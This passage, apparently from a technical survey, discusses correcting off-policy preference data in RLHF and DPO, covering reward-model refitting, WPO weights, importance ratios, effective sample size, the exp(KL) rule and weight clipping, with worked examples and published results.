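However, with Qwen 2.5 1.5B on TL;DR, resets alone left the win rate essentially unchanged, at 82.0 percent against 82.5, whereas OCRM had raised the same model's win rate from 80.5 to 89.6. Something other than the anchor, either the weights or the fresh reward model, may have helped OCRM there. On AlpacaFarm, with GPT-4.1 nano as judge, resets gave no consistent gain over an ordinary KL penalty. They were slightly better for the 0.5B Qwen model, slightly worse for the 1.5B and clearly worse for the 3B. OCRM's gains on AlpacaFarm were also small.

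Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, come closest to a replication, though three of the five also wrote the original paper. They trained Pythia 1B on TL;DR with a reward model fitted to only about 116,000 comparisons. Reinforcement learning without OCRM overoptimized badly and ended at 21.0 percent, only slightly above the 15.7 percent of the fine-tuned starting model. With OCRM and a refit every 100,000 samples, a single run reached 57.6 percent.

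The same experiment tests Ono and colleagues' own method, SignCert-PO. It keeps the reward model fixed and reduces or reverses the influence of any response that training would switch from encouraging to discouraging if the model's output layer changed slightly. It reached 60.0 percent alone and 62.3 percent with OCRM. Ono and colleagues describe OCRM as retraining on responses from the current policy, whereas the 2025 algorithm reweights the old responses, and they too report no run with equal weights. The jump from 21.0 to 57.6 percent is good evidence that refitting in rounds can rescue a failing run, but it doesn't show which part of the procedure is responsible.

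## Weighting pairs inside direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model to refit, so a correction for the source of the responses has to go into the loss that trains the policy. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced weighted preference optimization, which multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the current policy's probability of the two responses. The method needs neither new responses nor the propensities of the old ones.

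### Resampling the dataset from the current policy

The derivation starts with a thought experiment. Turn the dataset into a lookup table that takes a prompt and two responses and returns the winner, if that pair is on record. Now pick a prompt at random, sample two responses from the current policy, and keep the pair only if the table has an answer. Almost every draw would go to waste. But after enough draws, each recorded pair would turn up at a rate proportional to $\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)$. Running DPO on this imaginary dataset is equivalent to running it on the real one with weights:

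$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\pi(x,y_w)-h_\pi(x,y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad w(x,y)=\pi(y\mid x).$$

Zhou and colleagues stop the gradient at the weights, so each update treats them as constants. Without this step, the optimizer could reduce the loss on a pair by making both responses improbable. The weights still change as the policy changes, so WPO has no fixed loss to minimize. The policy stops changing when the weighted updates from all the pairs cancel out.

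The raw product of token probabilities is unusable for long texts. A 200-token response has a total probability of about $10^{-31}$ if its tokens typically have probability 0.7, and about $10^{-60}$ if they typically have probability 0.5. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean, which gives these two responses weights of 0.7 and 0.5. This makes training workable but departs from the thought experiment, where the first response would appear about $10^{29}$ times as often as the second.

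The geometric mean also depends on how predictable the text is. When many continuations are plausible, even the policy's own samples have low token probabilities. Zhou and colleagues want those samples to have weights near 1, so they calibrate the weights. Their default method, *sampled alignment*, divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token that the policy would sample at that position:

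$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right).$$

If the policy gives ten tokens a probability of 0.1 each, the divisor is $10\times0.1^2=0.1$, so each token contributes a factor of 1. If the policy instead gives one token 0.9 and another 0.1, the divisor is 0.82 and the more likely token contributes about 1.1. A simpler variant, *greedy alignment*, divides by the probability of the most likely token.

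### Results on chat benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback, a set of about 63,000 pairs whose responses come from other models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. They also built a mixed dataset with five responses per prompt from the starting model and one from GPT-4 Turbo, which also scored the responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions that uses an automatic judge. Length control offsets the judge's bias toward long answers. The DPO and WPO figures are averages over five seeds, with standard deviations.

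| Model and training responses | Start | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, other models' | 9.5 | 20.6 ± 0.7 | 24.4 ± 1.4 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B, other models' | 26.0 | 28.2 ± 0.5 | 33.8 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral 7B, mixed | 9.5 | 37.9 ± 1.2 | 42.0 ± 1.7 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B, mixed | 26.0 | 44.2 ± 1.2 | 45.8 ± 1.3 |

WPO is ahead in every row. On MT-bench, which has 80 questions and uses GPT-4 as its judge, the two methods' average scores barely differ. But after training on other models' responses, GPT-4 favored WPO over DPO in 60.1 percent of direct comparisons for Mistral and 58.1 percent for Llama. The paper's headline result is a 76.7 percent win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with Gemma 2 9B, but without a DPO run on Gemma, we can't tell how much the weights contributed.

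In an ablation with Mistral, DPO scored 20.6, and length-normalized weights without calibration raised the score to 22.0. Calibrating the weights raised it further, to 23.0 with greedy alignment and 24.4 with sampled alignment. Sampled alignment therefore added more to the score than the basic weights did. The weights also raised the score of IPO, an alternative to the DPO loss, from 25.0 to 29.4.

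The gains don't extend to the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tests include mathematics, general knowledge and truthfulness. WPO's average is 0.2 to 1.4 points below DPO's in all four settings. For Llama with mixed data, the score on grade-school mathematics is 66.7 with WPO and 75.1 with DPO.

### The missing denominator

Ackermann and colleagues object that WPO's weight omits the denominator of an importance weight, $\mu(y\mid x)$. The WPO weight matches the full importance weight, up to a constant, only if the behavior policy $\mu$ gives every response the same probability, and a language model that did so would produce gibberish. Calibration doesn't solve the problem, because its divisor is computed from $\pi$, not $\mu$.

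The lookup table in the thought experiment implicitly depends on the behavior policy $\mu$, because it has answers only for recorded pairs, most of which $\mu$ was likely to produce. Multiplying by $\pi$ doesn't remove this imbalance, so the weighted data follow a distribution proportional to $\mu(y)\,\pi(y)$ instead of $\pi(y)$.

In the earlier example with responses A and B, $\mu$ gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and $\pi$ gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The products are 0.24 and 0.14, so A makes up 63 percent of the weighted data instead of the correct 30 percent. The weights move the average of $f$ from 1.8 to about 2.5, which is part of the way to the correct 3.8. If the target policy were identical to $\mu$, no correction would be needed, but the WPO weights would still raise A's share from 80 to 94 percent.

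WPO has some justification for leaving out the denominator, since the behavior policy is often unknown. Nobody outside OpenAI can compute the probability that GPT-4 assigns to an arbitrary text, so the denominator isn't available for much of UltraFeedback. Ackermann and colleagues concede that assuming a uniform behavior policy may be reasonable in such cases, but they add that developers usually have access to the model that generated the data. That is true of their own experiments, but not of datasets that pool responses from many models. Even when the denominator is unavailable, leaving it out gives too much weight to text that is likely under both policies.

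### How pair frequencies change what DPO learns

The three-response example of Gopalan and colleagues shows the purpose of the denominator. The responses have true scores of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has a single parameter $\theta$. They ran DPO from a uniform starting policy with two sets of pair counts. In the balanced set, each of the three possible pairs occurs 10 times. In the unbalanced set, the first and third responses are paired 50 times, and each of the other two pairs occurs 5 times.

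The table adds two calculations that are not in the paper. They apply WPO's weights and true importance weights to the unbalanced counts, with $\beta=1$, and update the weights until training converges.

| Training | $\theta$ | Probabilities of the three responses | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, balanced counts | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
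| DPO, unbalanced counts | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WPO weights, unbalanced counts | 0.68 | 0.57, 0.15, 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Importance weights, unbalanced counts | −0.87 | 0.11, 0.63, 0.26 | 1.36 |

DPO correctly favors the second response when the counts are balanced, but with unbalanced counts it makes the best response the least likely and leaves the policy worse than it started. This happens despite good coverage, since the starting policy gives every response a probability of one third.

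WPO makes the error larger. At the start, all three responses are equally likely under the policy, so all pairs get equal weights and the first updates match DPO's. Those updates make the second response less likely, so its pairs lose weight and the policy moves further in the wrong direction. Calibration wouldn't help, because the divisor is the same for all three responses. True importance weights start at about 4.9 for the rare pairs and 0.49 for the common one, which cancels the imbalance at once. The resulting $\theta$ of −0.87 is close to −1.0, where the KL-penalized true score is highest.

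Gopalan and colleagues propose a different remedy, AuxDPO, which needs no propensities. It adds a trainable offset to the score of each response in the dataset, so that the offsets can account for preferences that the policy cannot represent. In this example, AuxDPO reaches $\theta=-0.50$ with either set of counts.

### Weights on one response or both

As with reward models, the weights make no difference to a policy flexible enough to fit every pair. When the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the reason is visible in the policy that minimizes the DPO loss, which *What Matters in Data for DPO?* derives:

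$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Weighting every pair's loss by $w(y_w)\,w(y_l)$ multiplies both $\pi_w(y)$ and $\pi_l(y)$ by $w(y)$, so $w(y)$ cancels in their ratio. This holds for WPO's weights and for true importance weights. A weight on only one of the two responses doesn't cancel.

In an ablation, Zhou and colleagues weighted each pair by only one of its responses. Weighting by the rejected response worked about as well as full WPO, which uses both. Weighting by the chosen response was worse than full WPO and, in most settings, worse than plain DPO. They conclude that rejected responses should resemble the policy's own output and that this matters less for chosen ones.

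One-sided weights also change which preferences the policy learns. Suppose people are evenly split between two responses with weights of 0.7 and 0.5. If only the chosen response's weight counts, the fitted probability that the first response wins is $0.7/(0.7+0.5)$, or 58 percent. If only the rejected response's weight counts, it is 42 percent. Weighting by the chosen response therefore favors text the policy already tends to write, while weighting by the rejected response discourages it. The ablation can't separate this effect from the benefit of on-policy data. Its result is hard to explain as purely a correction for the data distribution, because that correction requires both weights.

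*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also tested how response quality affects performance, using an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and UltraFeedback prompts. When the rejected response was the worst available, improving the chosen response from low to best quality raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen response was the best available, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 as the quality of the rejected response varied.

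These results suggest a drawback of WPO. The policy would rarely write many of the excellent answers that a stronger model gives, so WPO gives those answers a low weight. In the mixed dataset of Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's answers are probably among the most useful and the least on-policy.

Adding responses from the policy itself avoids this trade-off but requires new sampling and new labels. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, making 10 percent of the data on-policy raised the score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Increasing the share to 20 percent brought no further gain.

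### Independent comparisons with DPO

Ackermann and colleagues used DPO and WPO as baselines in their experiments on reward-model correction. The table gives win rates in percent, as determined by their gold reward model.

| Task and model | DPO | WPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 43.7 ± 0.7 | 47.0 ± 2.2 | +3.3 |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 77.1 | +1.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 64.5 | −0.3 |
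| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 71.5 | +1.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 10.9 | −1.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 64.5 | −3.1 |

They write that WPO gave "a consistent improvement" over DPO, but their results don't show this. WPO is ahead in three rows and behind in three, including both chat rows, and the average difference is 0.1 points. Only the first row was run with more than one seed, so most of the differences could be noise.

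The test is also somewhat unfavorable to WPO. The training pairs came from the same fine-tuned model that the policy started from, so there was little mismatch to correct at first. Ackermann and colleagues also used length-normalized weights without calibration, which is the only version in the public code. Calibration accounted for most of the gain in the original ablation. They knew the propensities, so they could also have tried DPO with the true ratios, but the comparison does not include this run.

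The two groups also report different results for longer training. Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral for five epochs and found that DPO's performance declined sharply after the second, while WPO's held steady. In the summarization experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, both methods got worse with longer training.

Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, tested WPO where the mismatch is large. They trained two speech generators, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS, on pairs of expert speech (chosen) and the generator's own speech (rejected). The expert speech came from either human recordings or a stronger synthesizer, Qwen3-TTS. The table gives word error rates in percent on two test sets (lower is better).

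| Generator and expert | LibriTTS: start | DPO | WPO | SEED: start | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, recordings | 3.87 | 4.59 | 4.81 | 4.27 | 6.33 | 6.58 |
| CosyVoice, Qwen3-TTS | 3.87 | 3.27 | 3.22 | 4.27 | 2.60 | 3.29 |
| GPT-SoVITS, recordings | 9.50 | 18.12 | 13.03 | 4.27 | 5.25 | 4.58 |
| GPT-SoVITS, Qwen3-TTS | 9.50 | 7.54 | 7.59 | 4.27 | 4.46 | 4.77 |

WPO has the lower error rate in three of the eight comparisons and DPO in five. With human recordings, both methods made both generators worse than before training. WPO's clearest advantage is for GPT-SoVITS with recordings, where DPO did the most damage. The results also depend heavily on $\beta$. When Vu and colleagues reduced it from 0.1 to 0.01 for CosyVoice with recordings, the error rate on LibriTTS rose to 29.8 percent with DPO and 25.6 percent with WPO.

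This pattern suggests that WPO limits the damage when DPO fails badly but offers no reliable gain otherwise. Consistent with this, at the lower $\beta$ the log-probability of the generator's original outputs fell by an average of 22.3 per token under DPO and 8.4 under WPO. WPO reduces a rejected response's weight as the response becomes improbable, so it stops pushing that probability down.

### DPO losses with real ratios

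Restoring the denominator gives the loss that follows from the importance-weighting identity:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\mu(y_w\mid x)\,\mu(y_l\mid x)}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\pi(x,y_w)-h_\pi(x,y_l)]\big)\right],$$

again with the gradient stopped at the weight. If the reference policy also generated the data, the weight costs almost nothing to compute, because it equals $\exp\big(h_\pi(x,y_w)+h_\pi(x,y_l)\big)$ and DPO already calculates both terms. The loss depends on their difference and the weight on their sum. DPO can widen the difference while making both responses less likely, and the weight then shrinks and the pair loses its influence.

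Importance weights are a plausible remedy for overoptimization, which also affects methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO, IPO and SLiC, in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) identifies the mismatch between the offline data and the policy as one of the main causes. Its method, IS-DAAs, uses importance ratios to estimate the training loss under the current policy from offline samples, and includes a way to limit their variance. It outperformed other forms of regularization in the paper's experiments.

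Weighting individual tokens instead of whole responses is harder in DPO than in a loss that sums a separate term for each token. DPO applies the logistic function to a total over all the tokens in both responses. A token's weight therefore has to go inside that total, where it changes how much the token counts toward the preference instead of correcting for how often the behavior policy produced the text.

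Whole-response ratios can become extreme within a single training run. In the CosyVoice experiment with recordings and $\beta=0.1$, DPO lowered the average log-probability per token by 0.348 for expert speech and by 1.448 for the generator's original outputs. For a pair with 100 tokens in each response, changes of this size would shrink the importance weight by a factor of about $10^{78}$, regardless of the behavior policy.

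## Why the ratios of whole responses explode

Small differences between two policies can make an importance-weighted average unreliable, because the weight of a whole response is the product of its token-by-token ratios. A hundred ratios of 1.1 multiply to about 13,800, and a hundred ratios of 0.9 to about 0.00003. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, attribute the excessive variance of importance sampling over sequences to this product. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) makes the same point about long agent transcripts, where the sequence-level ratios can span several orders of magnitude.

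### The log weight as a sum

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a response of $T$ tokens,

$$\log w(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log r_t, \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

If the $T$ terms are independent and each has standard deviation $\sigma$ over responses from the behavior policy, their sum has variance $s^2 = T\sigma^2$ and is roughly normal for large $T$.

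Importance weights average 1 under the behavior policy, because $\sum_y \mu(y)\,\pi(y)/\mu(y) = 1$. If $\log w$ is normal with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the average weight is $\exp(m + s^2/2)$, so $m$ must equal $-s^2/2$. The typical weight therefore shrinks as the variance grows, and a few very large weights keep the average at 1.

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would carry as much information as the weighted ones. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, compute it from the weights of whole responses with the standard formula

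$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \;\approx\; \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]} = n\,e^{-s^2}.$$

The approximation holds for large samples, and the last step uses the second moment of a log-normal weight, $\mathbb{E}[w^2] = \exp(2m + 2s^2)$. The interpretation also assumes the weights are only weakly correlated with the quantity being averaged.

| Unit | $s^2$ | Share of sample kept | Median weight | Share of data holding half the total weight |
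|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response, 100 tokens, $\sigma=0.2$ | 4 | 1.8% | 0.14 | 2.3% |
| Pair of such responses | 8 | 0.03% | 0.018 | 0.23% |
| Response, 1,000 tokens, $\sigma=0.1$ | 10 | 0.005% | 0.007 | 0.08% |
| Pair of such responses | 20 | 0.0000002% | 0.00005 | 0.0004% |

A $\sigma$ of 0.2 means that the two policies typically differ by about 20 percent on the probability of a token. For 100-token responses, this reduces the effective sample size to 1.8 percent of the actual sample size. Reweighting a reward model multiplies two ratios, which doubles $s^2$. The 278,496 comparisons in the language-model experiments of Ackermann and colleagues would then be equivalent to about 93 equally weighted ones. In the last row, the formula gives much less than one comparison, although the effective sample size of an actual sample can never fall below 1. Such a dataset probably contains almost none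 of the pairs that would receive most of the weight.

Some estimates avoid the doubling. Xu and colleagues estimate the *total preference*, the probability that a response from the target policy is preferred to one from the behavior policy. Only the first response needs a weight, because the second is supposed to come from the behavior policy.

### Where independence and normality fail

Independence is a fair approximation in at least one setting. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-4B to solve math problems with Python code and tracked the log ratio of the first $t$ tokens. At three points in training, its standard deviation closely followed $\hat\sigma\sqrt{t}$, as independence predicts.

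The spread in that experiment was small because the behavior policy was a recent version of the model in training. At most about 20 percent of the ratios at late positions fell outside the range from 0.5 to 5. If the log ratios were normal, their standard deviation would be about 0.6, and the effective sample size would be roughly 70 percent of the actual one. When a different model wrote the preference data, the two policies are not this close.

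Tokens in the same response also share a style. If the target policy has learned to write more formally, nearly every token of a formal response gets a ratio slightly above 1, and nearly every token of a casual one gets a ratio slightly below. Even a correlation of 0.05 between every two tokens raises the $s^2$ of the 100-token response from 4 to about 24. In other cases the variance soon stops growing with length, for example when two policies differ in how likely they are to refuse a request but continue almost identically after the first few words.

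Normality is the more doubtful assumption. The average squared weight depends mostly on log weights about $2s$ standard deviations above the mean. For the pair with $s^2=8$, this is 5.7 standard deviations, while the central limit theorem is a good approximation mainly near the middle of the distribution.

The normal formula can overestimate or underestimate the average squared weight. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives a binomial example that can be restated for a language with two words, in which every response has 100 tokens. The behavior policy picks each word with probability 0.5, while the target policy picks the first with probability 0.7. Here $s^2$ is about 17.9, so the normal formula puts the average squared weight at 62 million. The exact value is $1.16^{100}$, or about 2.8 million. The formula's value is too high by a factor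 of 22 because no token's ratio can exceed 1.4.

Real vocabularies allow much larger ratios. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on arithmetic puzzles, using responses generated by a frozen copy of the initial model. They tracked the effective sample size of single-token ratios, which should vary far less than the ratios of whole responses. It fell below half the actual sample size after 11 updates, three updates earlier than the normal formula predicted, because the ratios had a heavy tail. From then on, training with importance weights diverged from training on fresh responses.

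### Variance and the exp(KL) rule

The average squared weight is one plus the $\chi^2$ divergence between the two policies, so without any assumption of normality

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)}.$$

Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, express the required sample size through this divergence. If the token ratios are independent, Zhang and colleagues show that it compounds like interest:

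$$1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\big(1+\chi^2_t\big),$$

where $\chi^2_t$ is the average divergence at token $t$. A divergence of 0.04 per token multiplies the required sample by about 50 over 100 tokens, and by about $10^{17}$ over 1,000.

Weights so rare that they hardly affect a typical sample can dominate the variance, so the variance may exaggerate the difficulty of importance sampling. Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore study the typical size of the error, and find that importance sampling needs roughly $\exp(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu))$ samples.

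The KL divergence is the average log weight of responses from the target policy. If it equals $L$, a typical response from the target policy has a weight of about $e^L$, so the behavior policy produces it about $e^L$ times less often than the target policy does. Seeing enough such responses therefore takes about $e^L$ draws from the behavior policy.

More precisely, let $\hat I_n(f)$ be the weighted average of $f$ over $n$ samples from $\mu$, and $I(f)$ its true average under $\pi$. With $n=e^{L+t}$ samples, for $t\ge 0$,

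$$\mathbb{E}\big|\hat I_n(f)-I(f)\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\pi[f^2]}\,\left(e^{-t/4}+2\sqrt{P_\pi\big(\log w > L+t/2\big)}\right).$$

With only $n=e^{L-t}$ samples, even the average weight itself probably comes out too low. It is the case $f=1$, and its true value is 1. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

$$P\big(\hat I_n(1)\ge 1-\delta\big) \le e^{-t/2}+\frac{P_\pi\big(\log w\le L-t/2\big)}{1-\delta}.$$

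The two bounds are close if the log weight stays near its mean under the target policy. If the log weight typically fluctuates by $s$, the threshold is uncertain by a factor of $e^{O(s)}$ in either direction.

For normal log weights the KL divergence is $s^2/2$, so the threshold is $e^{s^2/2}$, whereas a threshold based on the variance would be $e^{s^2}$. For the pair with $s^2=8$, the two values are about 55 and 3,000. The gap can be much larger because the variance can be infinite while the KL divergence is finite, as *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out.

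However, 55 pairs would not give a precise estimate. Reducing the standard error of the average weight to 10 percent would take about 298,000 pairs, slightly more than Ackermann and colleagues had. The exp(KL) rule approximates only the logarithm of the sample size at which the estimate starts to work.

The rule also depends on the log weights being concentrated. Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, study the same problem when only the KL divergence is known. In the worst case, the number of samples needed for a relative error of $\varepsilon$ grows exponentially in $\mathrm{KL}/\varepsilon$, so for a 10 percent error the exponent is ten times the KL divergence, up to a constant factor.

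### How far a policy can move from its data

By the same rule, a dataset of $n$ examples can correct for a KL divergence of up to about $\log n$ between the target policy and the behavior policy. For 278,496 comparisons, this limit is 12.5 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. Each comparison contains two responses, so the limit is about 6.3 nats per response, or 0.063 nats per token for a response of 100 tokens and 0.0063 for one of 1,000. Ten times as much data would raise the limit for a comparison by only 2.3 nats.

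Training can move a policy much further than this. Vu and colleagues trained a speech generator on human recordings, and it moved by about 1.45 nats per token, more than 20 times the allowance of 0.063. That figure is an average over speech from the old policy, so it measures $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$, whereas the rule uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$. The two are equal when the log weights are normally distributed but can otherwise differ considerably.

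A KL penalty can keep the distance manageable. Suppose the reference policy also generated the data, and training maximizes total preference minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, with $\beta=0.04$ as in Xu and colleagues. The total preference starts at 0.5, since a policy beats itself half the time. A policy that raises it to 0.9 without lowering the penalized objective can be at most $0.4/0.04=10$ nats away. At 10 nats, the rule gives a realistic sample size of about 22,000 for responses but an unrealistic one of about 500 million for pairs. If another model generated the data, the penalty doesn't limit the policy's distance from that model.

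### Formal and practical overlap

A softmax output layer never assigns zero probability, so the importance-weighting identity holds exactly even for two policies that almost never produce the same text.

Block and Shetty use a more informative measure, *coverage*, which is the target policy's probability of producing a response whose weight is at least $M$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_M(\pi\,\|\,\mu) = P_\pi\big(w\ge M\big).$$

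Despite the name, low coverage is good. The behavior policy produces responses from this region with probability at most $\mathrm{Cov}_M/M$, so a sample of $M$ responses contains less than one of them on average. When $M$ is the size of the dataset, coverage is therefore roughly the share of the target policy's output about which the data provide no information.

Under the normal approximation, a dataset of 278,496 pairs misses 0.1 percent of the target distribution when $s^2=8$ and 28 percent when $s^2=20$. Two responses of 1,000 tokens with $\sigma=0.2$ give $s^2=80$, and the dataset then misses 99.9 percent. The dataset misses these portions even though the softmax guarantees positive probabilities in all three cases.

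### How a finite sample hides the failure

In the two-word language, a typical response from the behavior policy contains the first word 50 times and has a weight of 0.00016. A typical response from the target policy contains it 70 times and has a weight of about 3,700. Only one in 25,000 responses from the behavior policy contains the first word 70 times or more.

Suppose we draw 1,000 responses from the behavior policy, none contains the first word more than 65 times, and every count up to 65 appears as often as expected. The average weight is then 0.16, with an estimated standard error of 0.06, although the true average is 1. If the target policy wins 70 percent of its comparisons regardless of the word count, importance weighting estimates its total preference at about 11 percent. This estimate is off by far more than the standard error suggests. A single response containing the first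 word 70 times would raise the average weight from 0.16 to about 3.9.

The standard error is unreliable because it is computed from the same sample, which lacks the large weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any tolerance, there is a sample size at which a check based on the estimated variance passes with high probability, no matter how different the two distributions are. The sample size in the proof is impractically large, about $10^{303}$ for a tolerance of 0.1, but their simulations of the binomial example also show misleadingly small standard errors at realistic sizes.

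The effective sample size does better here, since it is only about 7 out of 1,000. It is often a useful warning during training too. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with responses from policies up to ten updates old. They capped the weights at 8, but the effective sample size still collapsed, and then the KL divergence spiked and accuracy dropped sharply.

But the effective sample size can also miss the problem completely. Suppose the target policy acts like the behavior policy half the time and otherwise gives one fixed answer, which the behavior policy gives once in a million responses. In a sample of a few thousand, every weight is then about 0.5. Equal weights make the effective sample size equal to the actual sample size, even though half of the target policy's output is missing. Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a different diagnostic, the largest weight's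 share of the total, and show with a similar example that it can fail too.

The average weight is a better clue in this case, because it is 0.5 instead of 1. This check requires exact propensities, and it doesn't work if the developer rescales the weights to average 1. An average near 1 doesn't prove success, since one large weight can produce it by chance.

Training can still work well when the weighted average is inaccurate. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights example answers by their sequence-level ratios and reports strong performance. Emphasizing answers the model is already fairly likely to write may help for reasons unrelated to estimating an average. This result supports the weights as a training heuristic, but it doesn't show that the weighted loss is close to the loss under the target policy.

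### Guarantees that assume bounded weights

Published guarantees usually deal with this problem by assuming an upper limit on the weights. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound for the reweighted reward model contains the largest weight $W$ as a factor, and Ge and colleagues' optimality result for misspecified models also requires bounded ratios.

Xu and colleagues use two conditions of very different strength. Their importance-weighting formula for total preference needs only finite weights, which a softmax guarantees. Their results on the accuracy of the doubly robust estimator require the ratios to stay below a constant, which their appendix calls $1/\epsilon$. The main text treats $\epsilon$ as fixed and leaves it out of the error bounds. The appendix restores it, and the factors are substantial:

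| Part of the mean squared error | Factor in the appendix |
|---|---|
| Variance with perfect propensities and a perfect preference model | $1/\epsilon$ |
| Extra variance from errors in either one | $1/\epsilon^{3/2}$ |
| Squared bias when both are wrong | $1/\epsilon^2$ |

Suppose the propensities and the preference model each have a root mean squared error of 0.1. The main text's bound on the squared bias is then proportional to $0.1^2\times0.1^2=0.0001$. If the weights can reach 1,000, the factor $1/\epsilon^2$ is a million and the bound becomes 100, which is useless for a probability between 0 and 1, though the actual bias may be much smaller. The theorem still holds, and for any fixed $\epsilon$ the variance still vanishes as data accumulate, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee at a realistic sample size. Xu and colleagues clip the ratios in their experiments and list high variance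 under large policy differences as a limitation.

For language models with a maximum response length, the weights always have a finite upper limit, but it can be very large. Even if no token ratio exceeds 2, the weight of a 100-token response can reach $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. The KL penalty gives a smaller upper limit when the responses were sampled from the reference policy. Because preference probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the policy that maximizes total preference under the penalty has weights of at most $e^{1/\beta}$, which is still about 70 billion for $\beta=0.04$.

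A small limit on the weights is realistic for some policies. If the target policy draws $k$ responses from the behavior policy and returns the best one, it produces any given response at most $k$ times as often as the behavior policy does. With $k=16$, no response has a weight above 16, however long it is.

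## Clipping, length normalization and self-normalization

The importance weights of long responses seldom stay small, so developers cap them or replace them with less variable quantities. This usually changes both the noise in the weighted average and the quantity it estimates.

Take the two-word language again, now with responses of two tokens. The behavior policy picks A or B with probability 0.5 each time, so it produces AA, AB, BA and BB equally often. The target policy picks A with probability 0.9. A token's ratio is then 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Suppose the four responses win 90, 50, 40 and 20 percent of their comparisons with responses from the behavior policy. The target policy's total preference is

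$$0.81\times0.9+0.09\times0.5+0.09\times0.4+0.01\times0.2=0.812.$$

The table applies each stabilizer to this example. The standard errors are for 100 responses with known win rates. Using single votes instead would add noise to every row.

| Weight | AA | AB | BA | BB | Large-sample value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.025 |
| Sequence-level ratio | 3.24 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.812 | 0.122 |
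| Truncated at 2 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.533 | 0.073 |
| Clipped to 0.8–1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.490 | 0.035 |
| Geometric mean | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.063 |
| First token's ratio | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.660 | 0.065 |
| Second token's ratio | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.620 | 0.064 |
| Sequence-level, self-normalized | 3.24 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.812 | 0.017 |

### Truncation and clipping

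Truncation replaces a weight $w$ with $\min(w,c)$. Since $\mu\min(\pi/\mu,\,c)=\min(\pi,\,c\mu)$, the weighted average converges to

$$\sum_y \min\big(\pi(y),\,c\,\mu(y)\big)\,f(y).$$

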